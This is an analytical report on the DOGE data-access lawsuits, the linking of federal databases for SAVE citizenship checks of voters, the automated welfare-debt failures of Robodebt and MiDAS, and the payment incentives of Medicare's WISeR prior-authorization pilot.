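Judges disagreed about much the same policy at other agencies. A New York judge restricted DOGE's access to Treasury records in February 2025, while judges in Washington denied preliminary relief over records at Treasury and the Department of Education. In Maryland, Judge Deborah Boardman restricted access at Treasury, Education and OPM, but a Fourth Circuit panel stayed her injunction on April 7, 2025 and ruled 2–1 for the government that August. The panel reasoned that when plaintiffs must win several independent issues, their overall chance of success is the product of their chances on each one. With a 75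 percent chance on each of five issues, for example, the chance of winning all five is about 24 percent. In their April 2026 ruling, Heytens and colleagues rejected this method, partly because the panel had not defined "independent" or said what to do when winning one issue changes the odds on another. If the same facts would decide all five issues, the overall chance could be as high as 75 percent.

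### Who is an employee, and what do they need?

The case before Bates concerns data at the Department of Labor and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It depends heavily on who employed DOGE's staff, because the need-to-know exception covers only an agency's own employees. The government says they were employees of whichever agency they were working in, including when on loan.

The facts in *AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor* (2026), Bates's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, show why the unions dispute this. Luke Farritor, a recent hire at the General Services Administration, went on loan to HHS on January 21, 2025. On his second day there, HHS gave him administrator access to its grant payment system. Farritor was also on loan to the U.S. DOGE Service and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and HHS has refused to disclose how many other agencies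 he was working for. HHS gave two more DOGE staff access to its systems in February, although the court could not establish that they were formally employed there before March 5.

Bates denied the unions emergency relief twice in early 2025, first because they had no evidence that the access would harm their members, and then because they had not shown that DOGE staff probably fell outside the exception. On March 31, 2026, he declined to grant either side summary judgment on the Administrative Procedure Act claims because important facts were still in dispute, including whether DOGE staff were agency employees. More than 14 months after Farritor arrived at HHS, the court still could not determine which agency employed him for purposes of the Act.

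The government describes DOGE differently in a public-records case brought by Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, arguing that DOGE is an advisory body to the president and so does not have to release its files under the Freedom of Information Act. The group replies that DOGE exercised "enormous independent authority" across the government, according to *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records* (Kunzelman, 2026). The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on October 13, 2026. Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute* reports that the justices will review whether the group can have limited discovery to find out if DOGE counts as an agency.

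The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since DOGE had teams within agencies as well as a central office in the White House. But if the government wins on both, DOGE staff could access an agency's files as employees of that agency, while the office that coordinated them could keep its own files closed.

Judges also disagree about "need". Hollander and Cote expected the government to connect the records to a particular task. Richardson, who wrote the panel's August 2025 decision, thought this unrealistic for people with a "broad and open-ended duty" to improve an agency, because they first have to learn how it works. Requiring them to specify the information in advance would demand "something just short of clairvoyance", he wrote, as quoted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Can Maintain Access to Federal Personnel Data, Court Rules*.

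Richardson has a point about the first weeks of a project, when nobody knows which system is at fault. But under this reading, the scope of an assignment determines how much data someone can see, and the executive sets that scope. On March 20, 2025, for example, President Trump ordered that the labor secretary and the secretary's designees receive "unfettered access" to state unemployment records, to the extent the law allows. The records include claimants' bank details, and the department's inspector general had kept them under strict controls. The next day, the Labor Department gave two DOGE staff access to them. If a broad enough duty creates the need, the exception does little to limit a president who can assign such duties by order.

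### What counts as harm?

Plaintiffs in federal court must first show a concrete injury. The unions compared DOGE's access to "intrusion upon seclusion", a long-established wrong that includes opening someone's mail or looking through their bank account, even if the intruder never repeats what they learn. The government objected that the plaintiffs had no complaint about ordinary Social Security employees seeing the same records. Heytens answered with the example of a psychiatrist who hands a patient's private journal to the office janitor. The patient would care which of them read it, even though both work in the same office.

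Richardson thought the comparison failed because the harm in such cases comes from knowing that someone is snooping on you in particular, whereas DOGE staff had general access to a huge database. This is a serious argument about how one person experiences the access, but it implies that staff could open a database on nearly everyone without injuring anyone in it, as long as they singled nobody out. In a dispute about power over a whole population, such broad access seems to make the harm greater.

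Even plaintiffs who have an injury must show that it is irreparable to get an early injunction. Heytens identified two remedies that a court might provide later: money damages and a permanent injunction ordering the government to repair the harm. Neither is certain to work. The Supreme Court held in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) that damages under the Privacy Act cover only proven financial loss, so a person may get nothing after a stranger reads their medical history. An order to delete data requires knowing who has it. A Washington judge has let a proposed class action by federal employees go ahead, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*, and that case may test the damages remedy.

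Judges applied this requirement differently. Cote found irreparable harm on June 9, 2025, but Bates found none on June 27 when he considered similar access at different agencies.

### How long did it take?

Cote's injunction came five months after DOGE first gained access at OPM, and her ruling that the access was unlawful came 21 months after DOGE first gained it. Boardman's orders had restricted access to the records of the plaintiffs in her case from February 24, 2025, until the Fourth Circuit's stay on April 7. For the next ten weeks, until Cote's injunction, neither judge's orders restrained OPM.

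One reading is that the courts worked. OPM withdrew the access, and the litigation produced a public account of who had received it. Cote ruled on whether the access was legal even though the government said the problem was over. Courts also intervened when the government put the data to new uses. In *League of Women Voters v. DHS* (2026), a Washington judge ruled against Homeland Security's use of Social Security data in its SAVE checks. On this reading, the government's 20 months of defending itself in Cote's court show that it remained under judicial control.

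The other reading is that relief came after the data had been used as intended. This fits Social Security better than OPM. Staff there had already used the data for immigration and election work in spring 2025, and the request that led to the cloud copy of the Numident came four days after the Supreme Court's stay. By the time Hollander allowed discovery, the agency said its DOGE team was gone. If courts accepted that as a reason to close such cases, an agency could grant access, let the team finish its work, and disband it without ever facing a ruling.

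The courts also depended on the government to describe its own conduct accurately. When the Supreme Court granted its stay in June 2025, the record contained inaccurate statements that the Justice Department corrected only seven months later. The Social Security Administration found the errors by reviewing its own files, while discovery that might have exposed them was on hold. The same problem affects the relief still available in Cote's case. OPM says it has found no evidence that anyone extracted data, so before she can enforce an order to delete copies, someone will have to establish independently whether any exist.

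## What changes when separate government databases are linked?

Most of the lawsuits over DOGE were about who could open one agency's records. Linking databases raises a further problem, because someone who can query them together may learn things that none of the original files contains. For example, a state's voter roll shows who is registered to vote, and Social Security's files show where people were born and what citizenship they had when they applied for a card. Software that joins the two can produce a list of registered voters who may not be citizens.

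### Joining two sets of records

Record linkage means working out which entries in two databases refer to the same person. It is easiest when both databases contain a shared identifier, such as a Social Security number. Names and birth dates are poor substitutes in a large population. If 30,000 people had the same name and their births were spread evenly over 60 years, they would form about 450 million possible pairs. With about 21,900 possible birth dates, roughly 20,500 of those pairs would share a birth date by chance. If the records also included the last four digits of a Social Security number, and those digits were effectively random, only about two pairs would match on all three.

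The agency also needs a matching rule, which sets how closely two entries must agree before the software treats them as one person. Some systems require exact agreement. Others give points for each matching field and accept any pair that scores above a threshold. A strict rule misses people who changed their name or whose birth date a clerk mistyped, while a loose one combines the records of different people. Whoever sets the rule decides which error will be more common, and on a long list a small adjustment could change the result for thousands of people.

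The size of the query also matters. An official who types in names one at a time needs some reason to pick each name, but can upload a whole list without suspecting anyone on it. Texas' *Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a case about federal citizenship checks, calls the move from single to bulk requests a "software-customer-service improvement". This modernization argument is true but incomplete. Nobody wants election clerks to enter a state's voters by hand, but bulk requests also turn a tool for checking applicants into one that can screen a population.

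Finally, the software combines the matching records from both databases into one profile. One match can also supply the identifier for the next. For example, if a Social Security record includes someone's immigration file number, the software can use that number to search immigration systems. Agencies can do all this without a central database by keeping their own records and answering each other's queries, as they do in Estonia.

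### When a correct match gives a wrong answer

Linking databases through a shared identifier makes a record collected for one purpose usable for another. The software that finds a person's file to calculate a pension can find the same file to check their right to vote, but the information in the file may only be good enough for calculating the pension.

Citizenship data is a good example. Social Security collects it for purposes such as establishing whether someone may work and qualifies for benefits. A noncitizen who gets a card and later becomes a citizen doesn't have to tell the agency until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. The old entry may do no harm in the meantime, but in a voter check it makes a citizen look like a noncitizen. A better matching rule would not fix this, because the software has already found the right person. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan noted in the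 main ruling on these checks, *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), that the agency's own documents warn that its citizenship data may not be current if someone uses it for other purposes.

### From the National Data Center to the 1988 matching law

The American debate about linking government databases began with a proposal in the 1960s for a computerized National Data Center in the executive branch. In 1967, Carl Kaysen, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, told a Senate subcommittee that the center would bring agencies' data "into a single consistent body" and in some way identify the individuals in it. The proposal caused a public outcry, and critical hearings in Congress effectively ended it.

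The Privacy Act of 1974 grew out of the same concern. Sooknanan quotes legislative history describing the aim of making it "legally impossible" for the government to assemble a "'1984' personal dossier" on a citizen. Agencies can still share records under the Act's "routine use" exception, but courts have looked for a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the original purpose and the new one. An agency must also publish a notice and invite public comment at least 30 days before it puts a system's information to a new use.

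Congress can authorize a link that the Act would otherwise obstruct, and it soon did. A commission set up under the Act examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which was still disclosing taxpayers' names, addresses and Social Security numbers, mainly to identify people who might not have filed a return. The commission thought the Act probably restricted this practice and recommended that Congress permit it in certain circumstances, which Congress did in 1976 by changing the tax code. Legislating took longer than an agreement between two agencies would have, but legislators voted on the exception and could set its limits.

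By the 1980s computers had made it practical to compare whole files, and Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. The Act requires a written agreement before an agency discloses records for a matching program, and it restricts what the recipient can copy or pass on. It also provides that nothing in it authorizes a national data bank that merges agencies' records on individuals, or the direct linking of their computer systems. This is weaker than a ban, because an agency that can't cite the 1988 Act as permission to build such a system can still look for permission in another law. Much of the current litigation is about whether any other law gives that permission.

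### The order on "information silos"

President Trump's order of March 20, 2025, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, treats the separation of records mainly as an obstacle. It seeks to remove that obstacle to reduce duplication and inefficiency and to help the government detect overpayments and fraud. These aims are reasonable, since a benefits office that can't see death records may keep paying people who have died, and applicants have to submit the same documents to several agencies.

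The order has three main requirements.

- Agencies must give officials designated by the president or an agency head "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and IT systems, for administration priorities related to waste, fraud and abuse. This includes consolidating records from different agencies.
- Within 30 days, agencies must rescind or modify guidance that acts as a barrier to sharing unclassified information. They must also list the regulations that govern access to data, including their Privacy Act notices, and recommend whether to eliminate or change any.
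- Agencies must take steps to give the federal government "unfettered access" to comprehensive data from every state program that receives federal funding, even if the data is in a third party's database.

The last requirement probably reaches furthest. States run Medicaid, food assistance and unemployment insurance with federal money, so their files cover many people who never applied to a federal agency. A federal official who wanted those files in bulk would ordinarily have needed the state's cooperation, which state officials could refuse. The order directs agencies to get the files despite such a refusal wherever the law allows.

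The order repeatedly limits its requirements to what is "consistent with law", and a president can't repeal the Privacy Act by order. But the president can remove internal guidance that is stricter than the law requires, and a career official may rely on that guidance to turn down a request. The order also requires agencies to open their records to people the president designates, but its definition of "agency" excludes the Executive Office of the President, so the president's own office has no matching duty.

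### Tax and Medicaid records

The order's stated purpose is to find fraud and waste, but immigration authorities have also sought data from tax and health agencies to locate people.

The IRS adopted a policy that allowed it to share thousands of taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities (Raymond 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, Reuters). A district judge blocked the arrangement in November 2025. On September 8, 2026, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, unanimously upheld the block (Bramwell 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The panel affirmed a preliminary injunction because the sharing "likely" violates the law (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*), so Raymond's headline is a little stronger than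 the decision.

The matching in this program may have been very poor. *DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing Plan with ICE Unlawful* (lamplighter, 2026), a user post on the news aggregator Drudge Retort, reposts a Courthouse News summary of an earlier finding in the dispute. According to the summary, a judge found that the IRS had broken the law more than 40,000 times by handing over addresses, even when immigration officials had entered random numbers as the ZIP code. If this secondhand account is right, the IRS accepted requests without a basic check that the requester had identified the right taxpayer.

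In 2025 the federal health department gave immigration authorities access to data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and a group of states sued. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco blocked the use of those states' data for immigration enforcement. In late December he relaxed the order, allowing the department to share basic details such as addresses, but not medical information, starting in the new year.

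At the start of 2026, immigration authorities could get a home address from Medicaid but not from the IRS, because different laws protect the two databases. Strict secrecy in one database achieves little if officials can find the same fact in another, and the more databases they can search, the more likely it is that one has weak protection.

### How SAVE became a check on voters

The largest of the disputed links involves Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system. In 1986 Congress told the government to create a system that states could use to verify immigration status, originally to check whether noncitizens qualified for public benefits. A 1996 law also requires immigration officials to respond when other government bodies ask about a person's citizenship or immigration status for any lawful purpose.

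The government's lawyer, Sauer (2026), writes in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* that states have used SAVE to check voters since 2005. Before 2025, each search required an immigration number, which most people born in the United States don't have. The system searched one person at a time and relied mainly on immigration records. If it needed more information, the user could ask the applicant to complete a form, with the applicant's knowledge and consent.

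In October 2024, before Trump was elected to a second term, Florida and Texas each sued the federal government because SAVE couldn't give a meaningful answer to most of their requests. Iowa, Indiana and Ohio later joined Florida's case. These lawsuits are evidence against the idea that a small group in Washington invented the need for a better system.

Trump's order on voter lists, signed five days after the silos order, also told DHS and Social Security to help states check voters' citizenship. The two agencies signed an agreement on May 15, 2025, and launched the new SAVE a week later. In its complaint, the League of Women Voters (2026) quotes the government's aim of creating "a single, reliable source" for checking immigration status and citizenship nationwide.

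1. An election official fills in a spreadsheet with voters' names, birth dates, full or partial Social Security numbers, and the reason for the check, then uploads it.
2. SAVE sends the entries to the Social Security Administration and searches the Numident, the agency's central file.
3. Social Security tells DHS whether the number, name and birth date match. It also sends a citizenship code, an indication of foreign birth or death, and any immigration number in the file. If the state supplied only part of a Social Security number, DHS gets the whole number for each match.
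4. If the record suggests that the voter may not be a citizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE uses it to search 16 more federal systems. An analyst reviews the case if those searches don't confirm citizenship.
5. The state receives an answer such as "U.S. Citizen", or a request for more information. If SAVE hasn't confirmed that the voter is a citizen, the standard agreement tells the state to contact the voter for proof.

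Some cases may never reach the human review in the fourth step. If there is no immigration number to search with, SAVE stops and prompts the state to supply one. Election offices probably don't have it, so the voter has to prove their citizenship without an analyst having reviewed their case.

The link also lets SAVE users query almost anyone with a Social Security number. Before 2025, SAVE had little information on people born in the United States unless they had dealt with DHS, such as by sponsoring an immigrant.

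### Who gets flagged?

The government told the Supreme Court that the new SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is about one in 2,270 of the voters checked.

The government can cite this figure to show that the system clears nearly everyone and leaves a short list for officials to examine. Critics can respond that it also suggests few noncitizens are registered to vote, and that some people on the list are citizens. Nobody has published the share of citizens on such lists nationwide, but when a system checks this many people, even a very low error rate can affect many of them.

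Suppose SAVE wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the people it checks, a hypothetical rate. Among 65 million people, that would mean 6,500 wrong flags. If these were among the 28,635 flags the government reported, nearly a quarter of the reported flags would be wrong.

The real rate could be higher or lower. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the voters flagged by SAVE had already proved their citizenship, according to The Washington Times (2026). The county may be unusual, so this proportion shouldn't be applied to the other 25 states. It may also undercount the citizens who were flagged, because it includes only people who had already shown proof.

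Four naturalized citizens in Texas described in sworn statements what happened after they were wrongly flagged as noncitizens. The state gave flagged people 30 days to prove their citizenship. Two of the four did so and stayed registered to vote. The other two lost their registrations and hadn't regained them when they made their statements. Texas had also announced that if anyone "deemed" a noncitizen had voted, it would refer them to the state attorney general for investigation.

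Sauer argues that SAVE never definitively identifies anyone as a noncitizen, and only reports whether the government can confirm that they are a citizen. This seems to conflict with the court's description of the system, which includes "Lawful Permanent Resident" as a possible answer. In any case, the difference between "not confirmed" and "not a citizen" is little help to a voter who misses a letter and is then removed from the roll.

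These errors do not amount to capture. The flags average about 1,100 per state, so even if every one led to a cancellation, they would matter only in a very close election. There is also no evidence here that anyone chose which voters to flag. The greater risk is that a later official could change the matching rule or press states to remove voters based on unconfirmed results.

### The rulings on SAVE

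On June 22, 2026, Sooknanan ruled that the new SAVE violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. The main Privacy Act issue was that Social Security had collected the information for work authorization and benefits, and she found no meaningful connection between those purposes and states' checks on voters. The agencies had published notices declaring the new use routine, but she held that a notice can't make an incompatible purpose compatible.

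The notices were also late. DHS published its notice more than five months after the launch, and Social Security published its own 12 days after that. DHS's required internal privacy reviews in July and September 2025 had already described the changes as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act, but the system stayed in operation.

The government's strongest reply relies on the 1996 law, which requires DHS to answer states' inquiries about citizenship and provides that no other law may restrict the exchange of such information with DHS. Sauer argues that this overrides any conflicting limits in the privacy statutes. Sooknanan thought Congress would have been more explicit if it had meant to displace them. The legal question is still open. A D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one not to suspend her order, but the dissenting judge, Gregory Katsas, thought the government would probably win the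 appeal.

Meanwhile, the Florida lawsuit had made the new system harder to undo, whether or not anyone planned it. In November 2025 DHS settled with the four states in that case by promising to keep searches by Social Security number and bulk uploads. The Florida court kept the power to enforce the settlement, so the four states already had an enforceable right to use the new link when Sooknanan struck it down. DHS switched the new system off after that ruling, but on July 7, 2026 the Florida court ordered DHS to restore the four states' access, over the federal government's objection. DHS then brought some features back for those states and left them off for everyone else.

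On September 25 the Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's order by six votes to three, CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026) reported. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, but allows them to look into individual cases. The majority reasoned that the order prevented the government from using the new SAVE to help with those inquiries before the midterms. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had not considered the harm to voters, NPR reported. The stay lasts until the D.C. Circuit has decided the appeal and the Supreme Court has dealt with any further petition, according to the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026).

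### From checking lists to making them

Originally, each state decided whether to submit its voter roll for checking. The Justice Department tried to change this by collecting the rolls itself. It demanded complete voter files from 49 states and Washington, D.C., and at least 18 states complied, according to *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade* (Rivas, 2026), an article on a site founded by the Democratic Party lawyer Marc Elias. The department passed files to DHS, which ran them through SAVE. It also arranged to share them with Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for possible election-law investigations. Participating states agreed to remove, within 45 days, any voters the department flagged as ineligible.

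Sooknanan struck down this policy on October 9, 2026 (CBS News, *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*, 2026). She found that none of the laws the department cited authorized the program, and she barred the department from continuing to use its existing files for this purpose. The department had argued that people on the rolls could count as "subjects" of voter-fraud investigations, which would have brought their records within one of its existing databases. She called this "nonsensical" because registering to vote doesn't put people under federal investigation. States can still use SAVE to check their own rolls.

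The department's campaign had made little progress even before the ruling. Most states withheld their complete files, and courts rejected its demands in dozens of cases. A few days after the decision, News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026) judged that the effort had "mostly failed". The Constitution leaves much of the running of elections to the states, so the department had to ask dozens of officials for their rolls. It did not have to ask them for the Numident, which the federal government already held.

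Another project requires less cooperation. In March 2026 Trump ordered DHS to compile a "Citizenship List" for each state, and DHS can use the revived SAVE to do this. Unlike in a voter check, the federal government creates the list, and the state then has to deal with anyone missing from it. States challenged the order, but in August the Supreme Court let it take effect for the time being. According to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026), the Court thought the states probably couldn't bring their claims yet, because the order was "an internal directive from the President to his subordinates".

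### Is centralization the danger?

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, June 2026) gives some reason to doubt that government databases are safe when they are scattered rather than centralized. It compares six AI systems: license-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, Israel's Lavender targeting system, a policing platform in China's Xinjiang region, and facial-recognition payments in the Moscow metro. It uses public documents, interviews and investigative reports to trace each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current use, and looks for features that could help authoritarian practices.

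The expected problem with centralized systems is that fewer people have the power to object. Moscow's Sfera system is the closest case to linked government databases. The city introduced it to make paying fares easier and connected it to other records, including passport databases. By 2022, 141 residents identified through Sfera had been detained over protests. The case shows how an autocracy can use a payment system to find its opponents. Because Russia was already an autocracy, the case can't show that linked data makes a country autocratic.

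The evidence on fragmented systems concerns Flock Safety, the American company that makes the license-plate readers. Its customers include businesses, homeowners' associations and police departments in thousands of cities, and private customers own the data they collect. Informal sharing between these customers and the police has given federal agencies a way around state laws that restrict the use of the data. Police have to record a reason for each search, but the reason is often too vague for an audit to establish whether the search was proper. No single decision can shut the network down because responsibility is spread over so many customers.

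This is a useful warning, but it is only one case. Sania and colleagues also left for later research the features that might prevent abuse, so their comparison can't tell us how often such systems go wrong. Their definition of a centralized system combines executive control with connections between many sources of data, but a system can have one without the other. Flock's cameras have many owners, yet the police can search across them and compare plates with national databases. The case therefore suggests that linked data can be dangerous without a central owner, but it gives no reason to think that databases nobody can search together pose the same risk.

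The federal government supplies SAVE's results from central data, and a state or county decides what to do about them. Sauer relies on this division to argue that the voters' organizations can't sue DHS, because any harm to a voter comes from the state that cancels the registration, and sharing Social Security data within the government injures nobody. If the courts accept both points, a citizen who loses a registration could still challenge the state, but it would be very hard for anyone to challenge the link itself, before or after a state acts on a result.

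## What happens when software decides who is eligible and who is pursued?

States decide what to do with a result from SAVE, but in some benefit and enforcement programs the software's result takes effect unless someone objects. Building such a system involves choices about how to treat people, and many of those choices look like technical settings.

### How an automated decision works

Suppose an agency uses software to look for fraud in unemployment claims. The decision has five stages, and someone makes policy at each one.

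1. The agency chooses which records the software uses. Yearly tax totals are easy to get, but they can't show what someone earned in a particular week. Officials can often add a source by signing an agreement with another agency.
2. Programmers turn the law into a rule, such as an earnings limit above which the benefit stops, or train a model to score each claim by its resemblance to past fraud. Retraining the model can change everyone's score.
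3. A manager sets the threshold, the score at which the agency treats a claim as suspicious. Changing it may take one edit to a settings page.
4. The agency decides what happens to claims above the threshold. It could ask a caseworker to look, send a letter, stop the payment or impose a penalty.
5. The agency designs the appeal, within whatever limits the law sets. A short deadline or a demand for old payslips can defeat people who are in the right.

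Much can depend on the threshold at which software flags a claim as suspect. Suppose 10,000 of a million claims are fraudulent. At a high threshold, the software might catch 60 percent of the frauds and wrongly flag 1 percent of the honest claims, giving 6,000 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones. At a lower threshold, it might catch 90 percent and wrongly flag 5 percent, giving 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones. Lowering the threshold catches 3,000 more frauds but puts 39,600 more honest people under suspicion. A legislature could reasonably prefer either threshold, but it will probably never vote on the question.

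American agencies generally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before they change who qualifies for a benefit. Guidance and internal procedure are exempt, and an agency can easily classify a threshold as one or the other.

### From caseworkers to system designers

Settings like these come from codification, which means turning broad legal duties into fixed tests, thresholds and records that software and reviewers apply. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, traces this change in two Dutch agencies, one that paid student grants and one that collected traffic fines. Officials first judged each case themselves. Later they typed the facts into a computer that guided the result, and eventually the software handled routine cases from start to finish while staff dealt mainly with complaints and exceptions.

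Discretion in these agencies had moved from caseworkers to the lawyers, analysts and programmers who converted statutes into decision trees. Bovens and Zouridis thought this shift could make treatment more equal, but worried that the usual controls on officials did not apply to the designers. Anyone who wants to steer an agency can also direct a few designers more easily than thousands of caseworkers.

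The American law professor Danielle Citron described the resulting legal gap in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Normally, a person facing an official decision is entitled to notice and a chance to be heard, and the public gets a say on general rules. Software can bypass both protections when it decides individual cases by unpublished rules. In one of Citron's examples, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, so the state was applying requirements that no legislature had passed, presumably without anyone intending it.

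### Robodebt and MiDAS

For years before the Robodebt scheme, Australia's welfare agency had compared its records with tax data. It found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest. In July 2016 the government began replacing this manual work with software that could send 20,000 notices a week. Ministers wanted to recover overpayments, and the 2015 budget projected A$1.5 billion from doing so.

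The method failed because benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, while the software averaged their income over a longer period. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose their job, and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so this person appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Unless they could supply better evidence, sometimes from years earlier, the agency could pursue them for a debt they didn't owe.

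In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, recommended clearer notices and a reassessment of the debts. A Senate committee wanted the scheme put on hold, but it continued under new names. Tribunal members ruled against income averaging in individual cases. The department did not appeal these decisions, and the tribunal did not publish them. The agency kept using the method on other people even after individuals had won their cases.

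By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million on the scheme to recoup A$785 million. In a Federal Court case that November, it conceded that debts based on averaging were unlawful. It scrapped the scheme in May 2020 and promised to repay 470,000 debts. In June 2021 a court approved a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion. After a change of government, a royal commission investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023.

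Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its own system, MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' reports, and sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly across a quarter, much as Robodebt did over longer periods. If the records conflicted, the system sent a questionnaire with a ten-day deadline, often to an online account the claimant had stopped checking. MiDAS could then find fraud without any employee taking part. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

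The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. A later state review found that 93 percent of 22,427 such findings were wrong. In another group of cases, where employees had played some part, the review found an error rate of 44 percent. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much human review helped, but having a person involved was clearly not enough to prevent frequent errors. Sania and colleagues concluded from their six case studies that human oversight can become worthless when users don't comply with it. In all, Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people, and in 2022 it agreed to a $20 million settlement.

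Robodebt did simple arithmetic and MiDAS applied fixed rules to mismatched records, so neither system used anything like current AI. They are also examples of unaccountable administration rather than capture, because there is no sign that anyone aimed the errors at political opponents, and no group gained lasting control of the state through them. Lawsuits and official reviews ended both practices, though Robodebt ran for more than three years before the government admitted its method was unlawful.

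### Medicare's prior-authorization pilot

Most government AI has less serious consequences than a fraud finding. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026) cites an analysis of 250 European cases in which public bodies used AI mainly to improve services and internal management. But agencies also use it to help decide who gets a benefit, and an American health program is among the best documented examples.

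Medicare is the public health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over and some disabled people. In traditional Medicare, doctors have rarely needed permission before treating a patient. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, changed this in six states on January 1, 2026, with a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. The pilot covers 41 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain. Private technology companies review the requests for permission, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

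In its invitation to vendors, CMS estimated that waste accounts for 25 percent of health spending, and it chose services for review that may be fraudulent, wasteful or of little value to patients. Private Medicare plans already use AI in similar reviews. The reviews also have a sensible medical argument behind them, since a patient who avoids a useless procedure avoids its side effects.

A doctor can ask the vendor for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the vendor review the claim before Medicare pays. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and patients keep their right to appeal.

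The federal health department called the notice that set up WISeR "guidance" and didn't submit it to Congress as a new rule, arguing that the coverage criteria had not changed. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026) rejected this argument. The regional contractors that pay Medicare's claims now have to follow the vendors' findings, so the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the vendors. GAO reasoned that new decision-makers, with new tools and a new form of pay, could change which claims succeed even if the written criteria stay the same. The same reasoning would apply to many changes that agencies treat as technical.

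GAO concluded that CMS should have sent the WISeR rule to Congress before it took effect, but the pilot kept running. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the rule (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*). A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill containing the ban stalled. The temporary spending law that left WISeR in place expires on December 11, 2026, which gives Congress another chance to stop the pilot.

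### How WISeR pays its vendors

Medicare pays its usual contractors the cost of reviewing claims, but it pays WISeR vendors a share of what it saves when they refuse one. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the formula for refused requests starts with the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the vendor's quality. HFMA, an association of health finance managers, reported that the American Hospital Association put the vendors' share at 10 to 20 percent of the savings.

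If a service costs $1,000 and the vendor's share is 15 percent, the vendor earns $150 for a refusal and nothing for an approval, ignoring the discount. EFF, which sued for the program's records, found that low scores for quality reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent, so even the worst score would leave the vendor with $135.

CMS has tried to counter the vendor's incentive to refuse. The vendor loses its payment if a refusal is overturned on resubmission or appeal. It can collect only once per patient for a given service and bears the cost of every resubmission, so careless refusals can be expensive. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a vendor's participation.

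These safeguards work best when patients and doctors contest bad refusals. If they give up, a wrong refusal earns as much as a correct one unless an audit catches it. House Democrats cited a 2018 inspector general's report that found 75 percent of appeals against refusals by private Medicare plans succeeded, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The report also found that people appealed only about 1 percent of refusals. Australia's Senate committee had identified a similar conflict of interest in Robodebt, where the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their real income.

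### What WISeR has done so far

The pilot has reduced the number of treatments. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a comparison of health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received steroid injections 15 percent less often than expected, and use of the other targeted services studied fell by nearly 20 percent. The effect was smaller in the second three months than in the first.

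The new requirement probably caused most of the drop, since use did not change significantly for services that CMS had planned to include but never did (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*). But the researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. We also can't infer from the drop how many requests vendors refused, because some doctors may have stopped offering a treatment once it involved more paperwork.

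The money at stake may be small at first. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF, a health policy research group, expected a modest effect in the first year, partly because relatively few patients use these services. But CMS has considered adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, according to a June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained.

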